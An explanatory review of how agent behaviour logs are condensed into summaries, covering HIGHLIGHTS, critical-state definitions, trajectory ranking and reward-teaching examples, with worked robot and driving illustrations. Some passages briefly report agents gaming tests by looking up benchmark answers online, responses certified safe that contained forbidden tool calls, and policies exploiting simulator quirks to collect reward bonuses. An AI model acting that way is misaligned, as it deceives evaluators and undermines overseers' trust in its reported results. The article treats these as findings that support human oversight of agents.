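# Explaining an agent's behaviour from records of what it did: how key moments are chosen and what they can show

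## What a record of an agent's behaviour contains and why it has to be condensed

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about its situation, takes an action, and then faces the situation that follows. Examples include programs that play video games, delivery robots, and the language models that now work on software projects for hours at a time. Most agents leave a log of what they did. People deciding whether to use an agent, or how closely to supervise it, want to learn from the log how the agent behaves, but the log is usually far too long to read. Researchers have therefore built methods that select a few moments or patterns from the log to show people instead.

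Most of the methods come from explainable reinforcement learning, a field that tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and counted 29 that summarise an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions. Most of those 29 do so by showing stretches of behaviour. Newer work applies the idea to language-model agents, whose logs are text. Researchers disagree mostly about which moments to include in the summary, and the disagreement is hard to follow without a few concepts from reinforcement learning.

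### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Its usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* reduces this to three signals that pass between the agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent receives a state, a description of its present situation, and responds with an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. "Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

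Designers choose the reward function, the scoring rule that produces the rewards, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for taking a piece. As Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) point out in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, an important action may bring no immediate reward, because the reward it leads to arrives many steps later. Searching a log for large rewards will therefore not reliably find the important decisions.

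A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. It is often called an "episode" or "rollout" (OpenAI, *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*), though strictly an episode is a run with a natural end, such as one game. A policy can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or it can give each action a probability.

Two further quantities measure how much reward the agent can expect. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The state value, V(s), is the expected total future reward from following the policy from state s onward. V(s) is therefore the average of the Q-values in s, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action. For an optimal policy, V(s) equals the largest Q-value in s. Researchers often discount future rewards in both quantities, so that a reward now counts for more than the same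 reward later.

A hypothetical courier robot carries parcels around an office building. It earns reward for deliveries and loses a little for wasted time and a lot for damage. It can keep left, keep right or go straight on. Its log covers 100 steps in three kinds of state: an open corridor, the edge of a staircase straight ahead, and a doorway on the left.

| State | Steps in the log | Q-values (left, right, straight) | Times taken (left, right, straight) |
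|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 90 | 8, 8, 7 | 30, 30, 30 |
| Stair edge | 8 | 8, 8, −22 | 4, 4, 0 |
| Doorway | 2 | 8, −12, −12 | 2, 0, 0 |

In the corridor the robot took each action a third of the time. If those shares reflect its policy, the state value there is (8 + 8 + 7) / 3, or about 7.7. The state value is 8 at both the stair edge and the doorway. The three places therefore have nearly the same state value, and only the Q-values show that a wrong move is trivial in the corridor but disastrous at the top of the stairs.

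### What a log contains

The simplest useful log of a reinforcement-learning agent is a list of states, actions and rewards. Even this takes care to read, because the agent may have had less information than the viewer. OpenAI's introduction distinguishes the state, a complete description of the world, from an observation, which may leave things out. Sequeira and Gervasio trained agents on a version of the video game *Frogger* in which the agent received only what lay to the north, south, east and west of the frog. Someone watching a video of the game sees the whole road and river, and could easily assume, wrongly, that the agent did too.

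The timing of the log also matters. Logs from training show the difficulties the agent met while learning, and later logs are a better guide to its final policy. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) used a method that ranks whole trajectories. It worked on a mixture of good and bad runs from training, but they write that most of a fully trained agent's trajectories are nearly identical in quality, which makes ranking them less useful.

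A language-model agent's trajectory is a text transcript of messages, written reasoning, commands to other software ("tool calls") and their results. According to *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), a full record typically includes the configuration of the environment, what the agent observed, what it wrote, which tools it called, the resulting state at each step, the timing, and how the run ended. The paper calls the part of a record used in a particular analysis a "view". A leaderboard might need only the final answer, whereas a safety analysis might need every tool call. If researchers keep only what the leaderboard needs, nobody can do the safety analysis later without paying to repeat the runs. Because the logs of a tool-safety study called GAP were public, Masters and colleagues could re-examine them, and they found that 20.6% of the responses the study had certified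 as safe included forbidden tool calls.

### Why nobody can just watch the recording

Amir and Amir (2018) argue in *HIGHLIGHTS* that people who are shown a full recording of an agent's behaviour may miss the important parts, because much of the recording will be dull and bored viewers will stop paying attention. Their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour.

Amir and Amir also have some evidence that showing only the start of a recording can mislead viewers. In one experiment, 40 people watched short clips of agents playing *Ms. Pac-Man* and chose which agent should play on their behalf. The easiest comparison was between an agent trained for 200 games, which averaged 2,262 points, and one trained for 2,000 games, which averaged 3,826. Yet clips from the start of play were particularly misleading for this pair. Amir and Amir suspect that the better agent took more risks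 early on, since viewers often called its play risky. The study was small and covered only one game, and this explanation is a guess, but the result suggests that the opening minutes of a recording are a poor sample of the rest.

Describing the policy state by state is also impractical. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) point out in *Summarizing agent strategies* that an autonomous car might meet far too many situations for a person to go through, because they vary with speed, weather, road conditions and large amounts of sensor data.

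The record of a language-model agent's run can be too long for a person to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write it up. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents. The run came to almost 13 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), 89% of them from the sub-agents. Reading it all would take about 650 hours, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Evaluators also usually have more than one run to examine. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) covers 21,730 runs and 2.5 billion tokens.

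A final score is short, but it leaves out too much. Pilditch and colleagues note that it omits strategies the agent tried and dropped, changes of course, recoveries from error, and attempts to game the test. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to help search the logs and found agents that had looked up the benchmark online instead of solving the task. A useful summary has to be more detailed than the score but shorter than the 650 hours.

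### The summarisation problem

Amir and Amir turned this into a formal problem. Start with execution traces, meaning logs of the agent at work. Choose from them a set of k trajectories, each consisting of l consecutive states together with the actions the agent took in them:

T = ⟨t₁, …, t_k⟩, where each t is ⟨(s_i, a_i), …, (s_{i+l−1}, a_{i+l−1})⟩.

The budget k represents the time and mental effort a viewer is willing to spend. The summary shows l consecutive steps at a time because a single state and action may mean very little out of context; one second of a car's driving, for example, is not informative. In the *Ms. Pac-Man* experiments, k was 5 and l was 40, so the viewer saw 200 steps of each agent's play.

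The formulation fixes how much to show but not what makes one set of clips better than another, and the methods differ on that second question. Suppose the courier robot's owner has time to watch ten of the 100 steps. Ten steps picked at random will include nine from the corridor on average and will most likely miss the doorway. Whether they give a fair picture of the robot or a useless one depends on what the owner wants to know. Amir and Amir mention several possible criteria, including how much the choice of action matters in a state, how often the agent meets such states and how varied the clips are. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, starts from how much the choice matters.

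When the summary has no fixed budget, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne suggest looking for the smallest one that comes with some guarantee, for example that it covers the range of possible states. They also assume access to a simulator of the agent. This is a stronger assumption than having only old logs, because a researcher can use a simulator to generate more behaviour, while logs contain only the situations the agent met.

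### Three levels of access

How an analyst can fill the budget depends on what they have besides the log.

Some analysts, such as an outsider with a transcript or a video, have only the states and actions (and perhaps the rewards). From the courier robot's log, they can count visits and actions. In eight visits to the stair edge, the robot never went straight on. A robot that picked among its three actions at random would do the same about 4% of the time, so this robot seems to avoid the stairs. It also kept left on both visits to the doorway, but a random robot would do that one time in nine, so two visits are only weak evidence of a preference.

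Other analysts also have the agent's own value estimates or action probabilities. For the courier, these are the column of Q-values, which makes the doorway stand out at once. An analyst with enough logged rewards can fit their own Q-values, but the robot never went straight on at the stair edge, so the log doesn't show what would happen next and the analyst can't get the −22 from it. Even the robot's own −22 is an estimate and may be wrong.

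The fullest access includes the agent's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes as it turns an input into an action. The written reasoning in a language model's transcript is text that the model produced, so it belongs with the rest of the log, not with the activations.

Many methods that sound as if they run on logs also need the agent's own estimates, and the terminology makes this easy to miss. Sequeira and Gervasio's 2019 framework, which looks for several kinds of "interesting" moment, takes "interaction data" as its input. This data consists of counts of states and actions, which anyone could extract from a log, and the agent's Q-values and state values. *IxDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023), a later version for agents built on neural networks, collects interaction data by running the agent and probing its learned models at every step, then adds observable data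 such as the reward and the action. Some training algorithms learn Q-values and others learn only action probabilities or state values, so only some of the measures are available for any given agent.

HIGHLIGHTS requires Q-values too. So does the 2025 method of Clifford and colleagues, who leave the case of an unknown policy and unknown values to future work. For that case they suggest inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Needing Q-values is a serious obstacle for anyone summarising an agent they didn't build, and especially for readers of transcripts, because a language-model agent usually comes with none. The nearest equivalent is the probability the model assigned to each token, which an ordinary transcript doesn't include.

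AI auditors use their own three-part scale, which doesn't match this one. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs for a system and analyse the outputs, grey-box access as limited access to its internals, and white-box access as full access, including the ability to retrain the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale for outside testers of the most advanced models. Black-box access has an important advantage over a log because the tester can put new questions to the system, while the reader of a log has only the record of what happened. Grey-box access can mean output probabilities, some activations, or both. The difference matters for summaries because a probability shows how strongly the agent favoured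 an action, while activations are evidence about how it arrived at that action.

### Summaries and explanations

A summary shows what an agent did, whereas an explanation gives the reasons. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne illustrate the difference with a system that recommends medical treatment. An explanation would give the system's reasons for prescribing a particular drug to a particular patient. A summary would present a range of patients and the treatment the system would choose for each. It is meant to show how the system behaves across situations, preferably before anyone relies on it, without describing the underlying decision-making model.

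The literature doesn't always keep to this distinction. Saulières's survey lists policy summaries among the methods that explain a policy, and Sequeira and Gervasio describe their summary method as a framework for explainable reinforcement learning. But in a footnote they say that the elements it extracts and the video summaries it produces "are not" explanations, and that users interpret the agent's behaviour themselves by watching relevant interactions.

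A clip of the courier robot keeping left at the doorway accurately records what it did. The robot may have kept left because it estimated that hitting the door frame would be a bad outcome. It may equally have learned to keep left wherever the corridor narrows, in which case it will hit the frame of the first door that opens on the right. The clip looks the same either way, so the viewer has to guess which explanation is right.

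## Choosing the moments where the action matters most

In the courier robot's corridor, keeping left, keeping right and going straight are worth almost the same. A clip of the corridor shows which way the robot went but gives the owner little reason to trust or distrust the robot, because no choice there could do much harm. One family of methods therefore skips such stretches and picks the states where the choice of action makes the largest difference to future reward. Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS is the standard example. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which proposes written summaries instead of video, still compared them against a version of HIGHLIGHTS.

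### Why a few states might be enough

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues make the best argument for this approach in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018). They point out that in many tasks, most states lead to much the same outcome whatever the agent does next. A car on an empty highway can speed up a little, slow down a little or drift slightly to one side without changing how the journey ends. But when the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car has to brake too. Huang and colleagues call states like this critical states. If they are right, someone who knows how the car behaves in its critical states loses little by not knowing the rest of its policy, since almost anything the car does elsewhere will turn out fine.

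Experiments with game-playing agents support the premise that the choice of action matters more at some moments than at others. In *Lazy-MDPs*, Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could let a default policy act and had to learn when to override it. Even when the default policy acted at random, the agents came close to the performance of DQN, a standard algorithm for Atari games, and sometimes exceeded it, while taking control in only a limited subset of states.

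In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a trained agent teach a beginner to play *Pac-Man* by suggesting moves. The teacher could make only 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Teachers that saved their suggestions for important states usually did slightly better than teachers that used them up at the start, although the difference was not statistically significant for some pairings of teacher and student.

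Both results are about reward, so an action that "doesn't matter" is one that makes no difference to the score the designers wrote. The courier robot's owner may care a good deal whether it keeps right in a crowded corridor, but if the reward function doesn't include this, the corridor will still count as unimportant.

### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

HIGHLIGHTS measures the importance of a state as the gap between the best and the worst action available there, according to the agent's own Q-values:

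I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Torrey and Taylor had used the same formula to decide when their teachers should give advice. They credit it to a 1996 thesis by Clouse, who used it as a rough measure of a learner's confidence.

The algorithm runs a number of simulations of the agent (50 in the experiments) and builds the summary as it goes:

1. The agent takes a step, and HIGHLIGHTS adds the state and action to a rolling record of the last 40 steps.
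2. HIGHLIGHTS computes the importance of the state.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the state gets a place. If the summary is full, the state gets a place only when it is more important than the least important state already there, which then drops out. A priority queue, a list that keeps its lowest-scoring member ready for removal, makes this quick.
4. Ten steps later, HIGHLIGHTS saves the rolling record as the clip for that state. The clip therefore holds 29 steps of lead-up, the important state, and ten steps of aftermath.
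5. Once a state has a place, HIGHLIGHTS waits 50 steps before it considers another, so that clips don't overlap.

The waiting period can prevent the most important states from being selected. As a ghost closes in on Ms. Pac-Man, importance may rise from one step to the next. The algorithm selects the first state whose importance exceeds the weakest clip's score, and the waiting period then excludes the more dangerous states that immediately follow. The viewer may still see the peak if it falls within the ten steps shown after the selected state, but the clip keeps that state's lower score and is easier to replace later. Amir and Amir accepted a one-pass design because it saves time and memory, but they note that the algorithm could easily work offline instead.

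A larger problem is repetition, because the most important states in a task often resemble each other. Suppose the courier robot's owner has room for five single moments, and ignore the waiting period. The robot reaches the stair edge eight times, and the formula above gives the stair edge a higher importance than the doorway, so HIGHLIGHTS will fill all five places with the stair edge.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant that Amir and Amir describe in the same paper, changes only the comparison. It finds the state in the summary most similar to the new one, for example by the distance between lists of numerical features. The new state must score higher than that state, rather than the lowest-scoring one in the summary. If the courier's summary starts with five corridor moments, the first stair edge replaces one of them. Later stair edges can't replace the first because they all score the same. If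 the doorway's features are closer to the corridor's than to the stairs', it replaces another corridor moment, and the owner sees all three places.

The result depends on the order of events, however. If the robot had met five stair edges first, the doorway could have entered the summary only by replacing one of them, and it wasn't important enough to do so. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV preserves variety already in the summary, but it can't add a less important kind of state to a summary full of more important ones.

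### Two definitions of a critical state

Huang and colleagues offer two ways to find critical states. One uses the policy's action probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions: it is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. A state is critical if the entropy is below some threshold t:

H(π(· | s)) < t

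The other definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average action:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a) > t

The entropy definition fails for many ordinary agents. Standard training rewards an agent only for its score, so it doesn't encourage the agent to vary its actions when several are equally good. A courier robot that always kept left in the corridor would have zero entropy there, so the definition would count the corridor as critical even though keeping right is just as good.

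Huang and colleagues use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward at every step. The agent maximises the expected sum of R + αH, where R is the reward, H is the entropy of its action probabilities and α sets the size of the bonus. Such an agent acts randomly where this loses little reward and commits to an action where a mistake would lose more reward than the bonus adds. Its low-entropy states are therefore the ones where the action matters.

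Even with this training, they found the definition based on Q-values more reliable. The policy can learn to collect the bonus by exploiting quirks of the environment. For example, if the simulator clips every extreme steering command to the same limit, the agent can vary its commands beyond that limit without changing what the car does.

The choice of formula can change which moment comes out on top. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) offers another option, the variance of the Q-values across actions. The four measures give these scores for the courier robot, with entropy calculated from the shares of actions in its log:

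| Measure | Corridor | Stair edge | Doorway | Most critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest Q-value | 1 | 30 | 20 | Stair edge |
| Highest minus mean Q-value | 0.33 | 10 | 13.3 | Doorway |
| Variance of Q-values | 0.22 | 200 | 88.9 | Stair edge |
| Entropy (lower is more critical) | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0 | Doorway |

At the stair edge, one move is disastrous and two are fine. At the doorway, only one move is right, but the wrong ones do less damage. The highest action value minus the lowest gives the loss from the worst possible mistake, while the highest minus the mean gives the expected loss from picking an action at random. An owner who fears the worst accident should want to see the stairs, or the doorway if the concern is where the robot has the fewest good moves.

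Subtracting the lowest action value from the highest also has a weakness, which Amir and Amir acknowledge. The result depends on which actions are available, including ones that no sensible agent would take. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a car on a straight, empty road. The state looks harmless, but it counts as critical because a sudden turn of the wheel would put the car into a wall.

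The same thing happens to the courier robot if it gains a fourth action, ramming the wall, worth −22 everywhere. The highest value minus the lowest is then 30 in all three places, so this measure no longer distinguishes between them. The highest value minus the mean is 7.75 in the corridor, 15 at the stair edge and 17.5 at the doorway. This measure still ranks the three places in the same order, but the corridor looks far more critical than before. *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* suggests giving more weight to plausible actions.

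### What viewers learned from the clips

Amir and Amir's *Ms. Pac-Man* experiments included agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agent trained for 400 games averaged 2,732 points. Participants compared two agents at a time, without seeing their scores, and earned ten cents whenever they chose the better one.

In the first experiment, the 40 participants judged the agents from HIGHLIGHTS clips, from random clips and from the opening of play. The odds of choosing correctly were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with opening clips, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If half the choices were correct with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean about 70% were correct with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the 400-game and 2,000-game agents.

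The second experiment, with 48 people, compared random clips with both versions of the algorithm. The odds ratio over random clips was 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair of agents (200-game and 400-game), with an odds ratio of 4.2.

Many participants explained that choice by saying that the 200-game agent's summary showed a ghost catching it. They picked the right agent, but one capture is weak evidence, because good players get caught too. Amir and Amir warn that viewers may give too much weight to single events, and suggest that summaries should convey how likely each situation is.

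Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate than random clips did on the 400-game and 2,000-game pair, but no more confident. In the second, it made them more accurate overall, again with no difference in confidence. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary feel they have seen enough because they don't know what it left out.

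The agents in these experiments also differed a lot in skill. *I Don't Think So* (2021) found that viewers of HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to pick the better agent when all the agents played decently. The paper was testing an alternative that shows where two agents disagree.

Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether people would trust an agent appropriately, including knowing when to take over from it. Their first study used the video game *Pong*, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. It had 72 participants in six groups. Five groups saw sets of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand, with each set either correct or containing one error. The sixth read only that the policy won 95% of its games. Everyone then decided whether to take control in six test situations, two of which were critical.

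When the set showed the paddle making a wrong move, people trusted the policy less, were less willing to deploy it and were more likely to think that it needed their help (p < 0.0001 for all three). People who saw a set that left out a critical state, or that presented a harmless state as critical, did not give significantly lower ratings. They tended to take control somewhat more often in the critical situations, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Even among people who saw a correct set, nearly half took control in situations that the policy could handle.

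The second study used real trained policies in a highway-driving simulator and had 60 participants. One policy had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 and crashed once every 640 steps, and failed in a few simple traffic situations the better policy could handle. To avoid repetition, Huang and colleagues took the most critical 10% of 10,000 recorded steps, grouped them into ten clusters and showed some participants the most critical state from each. Other participants saw ten random states or one minute of driving. The clustering used activations from the policy's last hidden layer, so this method needs more access to the policy than HIGHLIGHTS does.

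People who saw critical states tended to give the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the interaction between the type of summary and the quality of the policy (p = 0.1). However, they were significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), while the other two groups made no such distinction.

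Seeing critical states helped people tell the two policies apart, but it also made them less willing than the other groups to take control from either policy, including the worse one, which failed in simple traffic.

### When the agent is wrong about what matters

All these methods score moments with the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. A courier robot that has never fallen down the stairs, for example, might value going straight at the stair edge at 7 instead of −22. The importance of the stair edge would then drop from 30 to 1, so the summary would leave it out and the owner would learn nothing about the stairs.

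Torrey and Taylor avoided this problem by using a teacher that had finished training. They argued that the formula measured importance, and not just confidence, because the Q-values were fully learned. HIGHLIGHTS applies the formula to agents of any quality. Amir and Amir admit that low-quality agents may fail to recognise the states that people would consider important. In their first experiment, viewers significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS summaries only for the best agent, and they offer inaccurate Q-values as one possible reason. (The other is that the weaker agents had fewer skills to show.)

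Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of score directly. They defined "true criticality" as the expected loss of reward when an agent acts at random for n steps and then returns to its policy. To estimate it, they saved the game at a chosen moment and replayed it from there many times with different random actions. They then compared these estimates with a score that takes little compute and is available during play. For agents trained with the APE-X algorithm, this score was the highest Q-value minus the lowest, which is the HIGHLIGHTS measure. For agents trained with the A3C algorithm, which supplies action probabilities, it was the highest log probability minus the lowest.

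The importance scores had a weak and noisy relationship with true criticality. In the space-shooter game *Beamrider*, many moments with high importance scores had a true criticality near zero. In *Pong*, the A3C agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, yet its importance scores seemed to underestimate some situations. Importance scores can therefore be inaccurate even when the agent plays well.

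The scores were still far better than chance. Over 100 games of *Beamrider*, the moment just before the agent's destruction was among the top 5% of scores in 47% of cases for the A3C agent and 22% for the APE-X agent, compared with about 5% if scores were unrelated to danger. But the 22% figure is for the HIGHLIGHTS measure, so someone who reviewed only the top-scoring moments would have missed nearly four in five of the fatal ones.

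Small errors in Q-values can also distort the ranking. According to *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the average gap between the values of the best and second-best actions in the Atari game *Seaquest* was about 0.04, while the average state value was about 15. An error of 1% of the state value is almost four times that gap. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) also describes such gaps as often quite small, and presents a training method that widens them relative to the size of the Q-values in most games.

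Small gaps partly support the critical-states view that the choice between good actions rarely matters. But the highest estimate minus the lowest also reflects the errors that help make those estimates extreme, so a state where the choice of action doesn't matter can look important just because the agent's estimates are inaccurate. If every action in a state is equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the gap will average about 1.7 standard deviations of the error with three actions and 3.6 with eighteen.

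Huang and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a wrong list of critical states is useful because it shows where the agent is wrong. Their example is a self-driving car whose list includes stopping at an empty crosswalk. A passenger who sees this can conclude that the car has misunderstood something about driving and refuse to get in. If the list leaves out pedestrians who cross where there is no crosswalk, the passenger knows to take over when one appears. On this view, the summary should show what the agent treats as important, including its mistakes, because correcting the list would hide them.

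The reply works for visible mistakes but is much less convincing for omissions, because viewers have to notice that something is missing. In the *Pong* study, trust fell sharply when viewers saw a wrong move but not when a critical state was missing, even though the game was simple and the sets were small. A real driving summary has ten states drawn from thousands, so a missing pedestrian might only mean that another state from the same cluster scored higher. Huang and colleagues concede that their approach demands a lot of viewers, who must know the task well and infer from a few examples what else the agent would treat as critical.

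They also leave open what to do about an agent that performs very well but has the wrong critical states. They suspect it shouldn't be trusted, because it will probably fail in unfamiliar situations. Grushin and colleagues seem to have trained such an agent to play *Pong*, but they tested it only on the same game, so its scores don't show whether it would fail in unfamiliar situations.

A state can also be missing because the agent never reached it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a goal from one room of a four-room maze. They showed people runs containing the agent's ten lowest-entropy states, then placed it in a different room, where it usually failed, and asked which of three videos showed what it did next. People answered correctly 14.6% of the time, compared with the 33%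 expected from guessing. None of the selected runs had entered the new room, and one of the wrong videos showed an agent that always succeeded, so many viewers may have expected the agent to succeed as it had in the earlier runs.

Random runs did even worse, at 4%. Runs that began in many different parts of the maze did better, at 36.4%, but that was barely above guessing, and each group had only ten people. *Explaining robot policies* (2021) similarly reports that critical states help people understand a policy faster when there are many possible states, but that states the robot would not visit on its own are more helpful when conditions change.

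Some ways of scoring moments depend less on the agent's own estimates. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. Grushin and colleagues' replays measure the actual loss, but they need a simulator and are too slow to use during play. They can also give a low true criticality to a moment when the agent's policy is already steering it towards destruction, because random actions may then do no worse. A human expert could score the states instead, but *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning* notes that scoring every state may be difficult and that people may miss dangers like the wall beside the straight road.

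*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the states where the action matters most need not be the ones the agent is trying to reach, a limitation that better estimates would not remove. In its *Pac-Man* example, the important states were all right next to food, where eating and turning away lead to very different rewards. Clips of those states show that the agent eats, but not where it is heading.

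### Ranking whole runs

Clifford and colleagues try to capture that longer-term direction by scoring whole trajectories. They start with highest minus lowest Q-value, ΔQ(s), and multiply it by a second term, R(s, a). The importance of a trajectory is the average of the product over its steps:

I(τ) = (1 / |τ|) Σ ΔQ(s) × R(s, a)

Several versions of R were tried, including one based on how decisive the policy is. The best was meant to measure closeness to the goal by dividing the value of the current state by the value of the final state and ignoring the sign.

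Among the mixed training runs from *LunarLander*, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the five that this formula ranked highest averaged 207 points and 319 steps. The top five by ΔQ alone averaged 117 points and 1,000 steps, which is the time limit, so those spacecraft never finished landing. Perhaps a spacecraft hovering in a precarious position keeps a high average ΔQ because its next action always matters. In *Acrobot*, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the two rankings gave nearly the same average, 68.8 steps with the formula and 70 with ΔQ alone.

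Clifford and colleagues then looked at the top run under each ranking. At each step, they made the agent take a different action from the one it had taken and let the policy continue from there. Every change led to a worse result in the run selected by their formula, but some led to a better result in the run selected by ΔQ alone. They present the comparison as an answer to the question "Why this path and not another?"

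The tests show that the formula can find successful runs. This is a modest achievement, because the logs contain the rewards and anyone could find successful runs by sorting on total reward, without any Q-values. The closeness term also behaves oddly in *Acrobot*. The agent loses a point at every step, so state values are negative, and more negative further from the goal. As written, the ratio would then give more weight to states far from the goal than to states near it.

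The method still relies on the trained agent's own value estimates, so the dispute about those estimates applies to it too. Showing only the best runs would also hide what many owners want to know, such as how often the spacecraft crashes. Clifford and colleagues measured rewards and run lengths but did not test the explanations on people.

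## Choosing examples from which a viewer can infer the agent's goal or policy

An important moment can teach the viewer very little. If a lorry stops suddenly in front of a self-driving car, HIGHLIGHTS would rate the moment highly, but the car would brake whether its policy was aggressive or cautious. Watching the clip therefore doesn't help the viewer predict how the car will merge into a busy lane.

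*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims to help people anticipate what a robot will do in situations they have never seen it handle. No summary can show every situation, so viewers have to generalise, and the best examples depend on how they do it. It therefore makes sense to model how the viewer learns, then search for the examples that would lead such a viewer to the right conclusion. Researchers call this machine teaching or algorithmic teaching.

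The viewer in their model tries to infer the agent's goal. They argue that a robot's behaviour follows from its reward function, so a person who understands the trade-offs in that function knows what to expect in new situations, even if they couldn't write the function down. A passenger who knows that a car prioritises safety far above speed will expect it to brake and merge behind another car, and won't be alarmed when it does.

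### Teaching a reward function

Huang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

The features φ measure things like closeness to another car or how sharply the car accelerates, and the weights θ set how much each one counts. The viewer knows the features but not the weights. They start with a belief P(θ) about the weights and update it by Bayes' rule after each example:

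P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(example 1 | θ) × P(example 2 | θ) × …

Inferring the agent's goal from examples is inverse reinforcement learning with the usual roles swapped, since a person infers the reward function of a machine. The algorithm that picks the examples is given the true weights of that function. At each step it greedily adds the environment in which the car's behaviour would most increase the viewer's belief in those weights. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example helps.

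In an invented example, a car has to move into the right-hand lane. It loses 3 points if it waits or slows down to merge behind another car, and w points for each unit of closeness if it merges ahead. The viewer thinks w is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 8. The true value is 2.

| Situation | Cost of merging at once | Cost of waiting | w = 1 | w = 2 (true) | w = 4 | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
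| Empty lane | 0 | 3 | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| Car beside a wide gap | w | 3 | Ahead | Ahead | Behind | Behind |
| Car beside a narrow gap | 2w | 3 | Ahead | Behind | Behind | Behind |

In the empty lane, the car would merge immediately under all four candidate values, so the example rules out none of them and the viewer's belief in the true value stays at 1/4. At the wide gap the car merges ahead, which rules out 4 and 8 and raises the belief to 1/2. At the narrow gap it merges behind, which rules out only 1 and on its own would raise the belief to 1/3. The greedy algorithm therefore shows the wide gap and then the narrow gap, which leaves only the true value, and it never shows the empty lane.

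Choosing examples greedily is close to optimal when examples only eliminate candidates and the viewer initially considers all candidates equally likely. An example eliminates the same candidates whenever it appears, so saving it for later never makes it more useful.

However, the invented viewer calculates exactly what the car would do under each candidate reward function and rules out any that doesn't match the example. This exact inference becomes unrealistic once the car can follow any path, because almost every set of weights then produces a slightly different path, and a human passenger would never notice most of the differences. For an exact viewer, the algorithm of Huang and colleagues needed only one example to eliminate every wrong reward function.

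Their alternative is a set of approximate viewers. One kind drops a candidate only if the path it predicts is further than some threshold from the path the car took. Another keeps every candidate but multiplies its probability by e^(−λd), where d is the distance between the two paths and λ sets how steeply the probability falls with distance. They measured distance by the reward lost, by how far apart the paths lay on the road, or by whether both paths used the same manoeuvre. Combining these options gave five distinct viewers.

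### The driving study

The simulator had 21,216 highway situations, each with three lanes and one other car. In some of them, the agent's car had to choose whether to merge ahead of the other car or behind it, follow it or overtake it, or speed up to escape it or change lanes to let it pass. In most, the agent's car could reach its goal without interacting with the other car.

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each participant watched examples chosen for the exact viewer or for one of the five approximate ones. Then, for each of six new situations, they picked which of four paths best matched the car's driving style. Their score was their confidence from 1 to 7, made negative if they were wrong.

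People scored highest when the examples were chosen using a model of a viewer who rules out a candidate only when its path is visibly far from the real one. They scored significantly higher than people who saw the single example chosen for a viewer who does exact inference (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues picked this model as the best of five after seeing the scores, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Most of the approximate models did little better than exact inference. The number of examples made no apparent difference (r = 0.03).

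They then tested whether choosing examples worked better than showing random ones. Another 33 people, 28 of whom passed the check, watched the car in eight random situations. People who saw the best model's examples scored higher than those who saw random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

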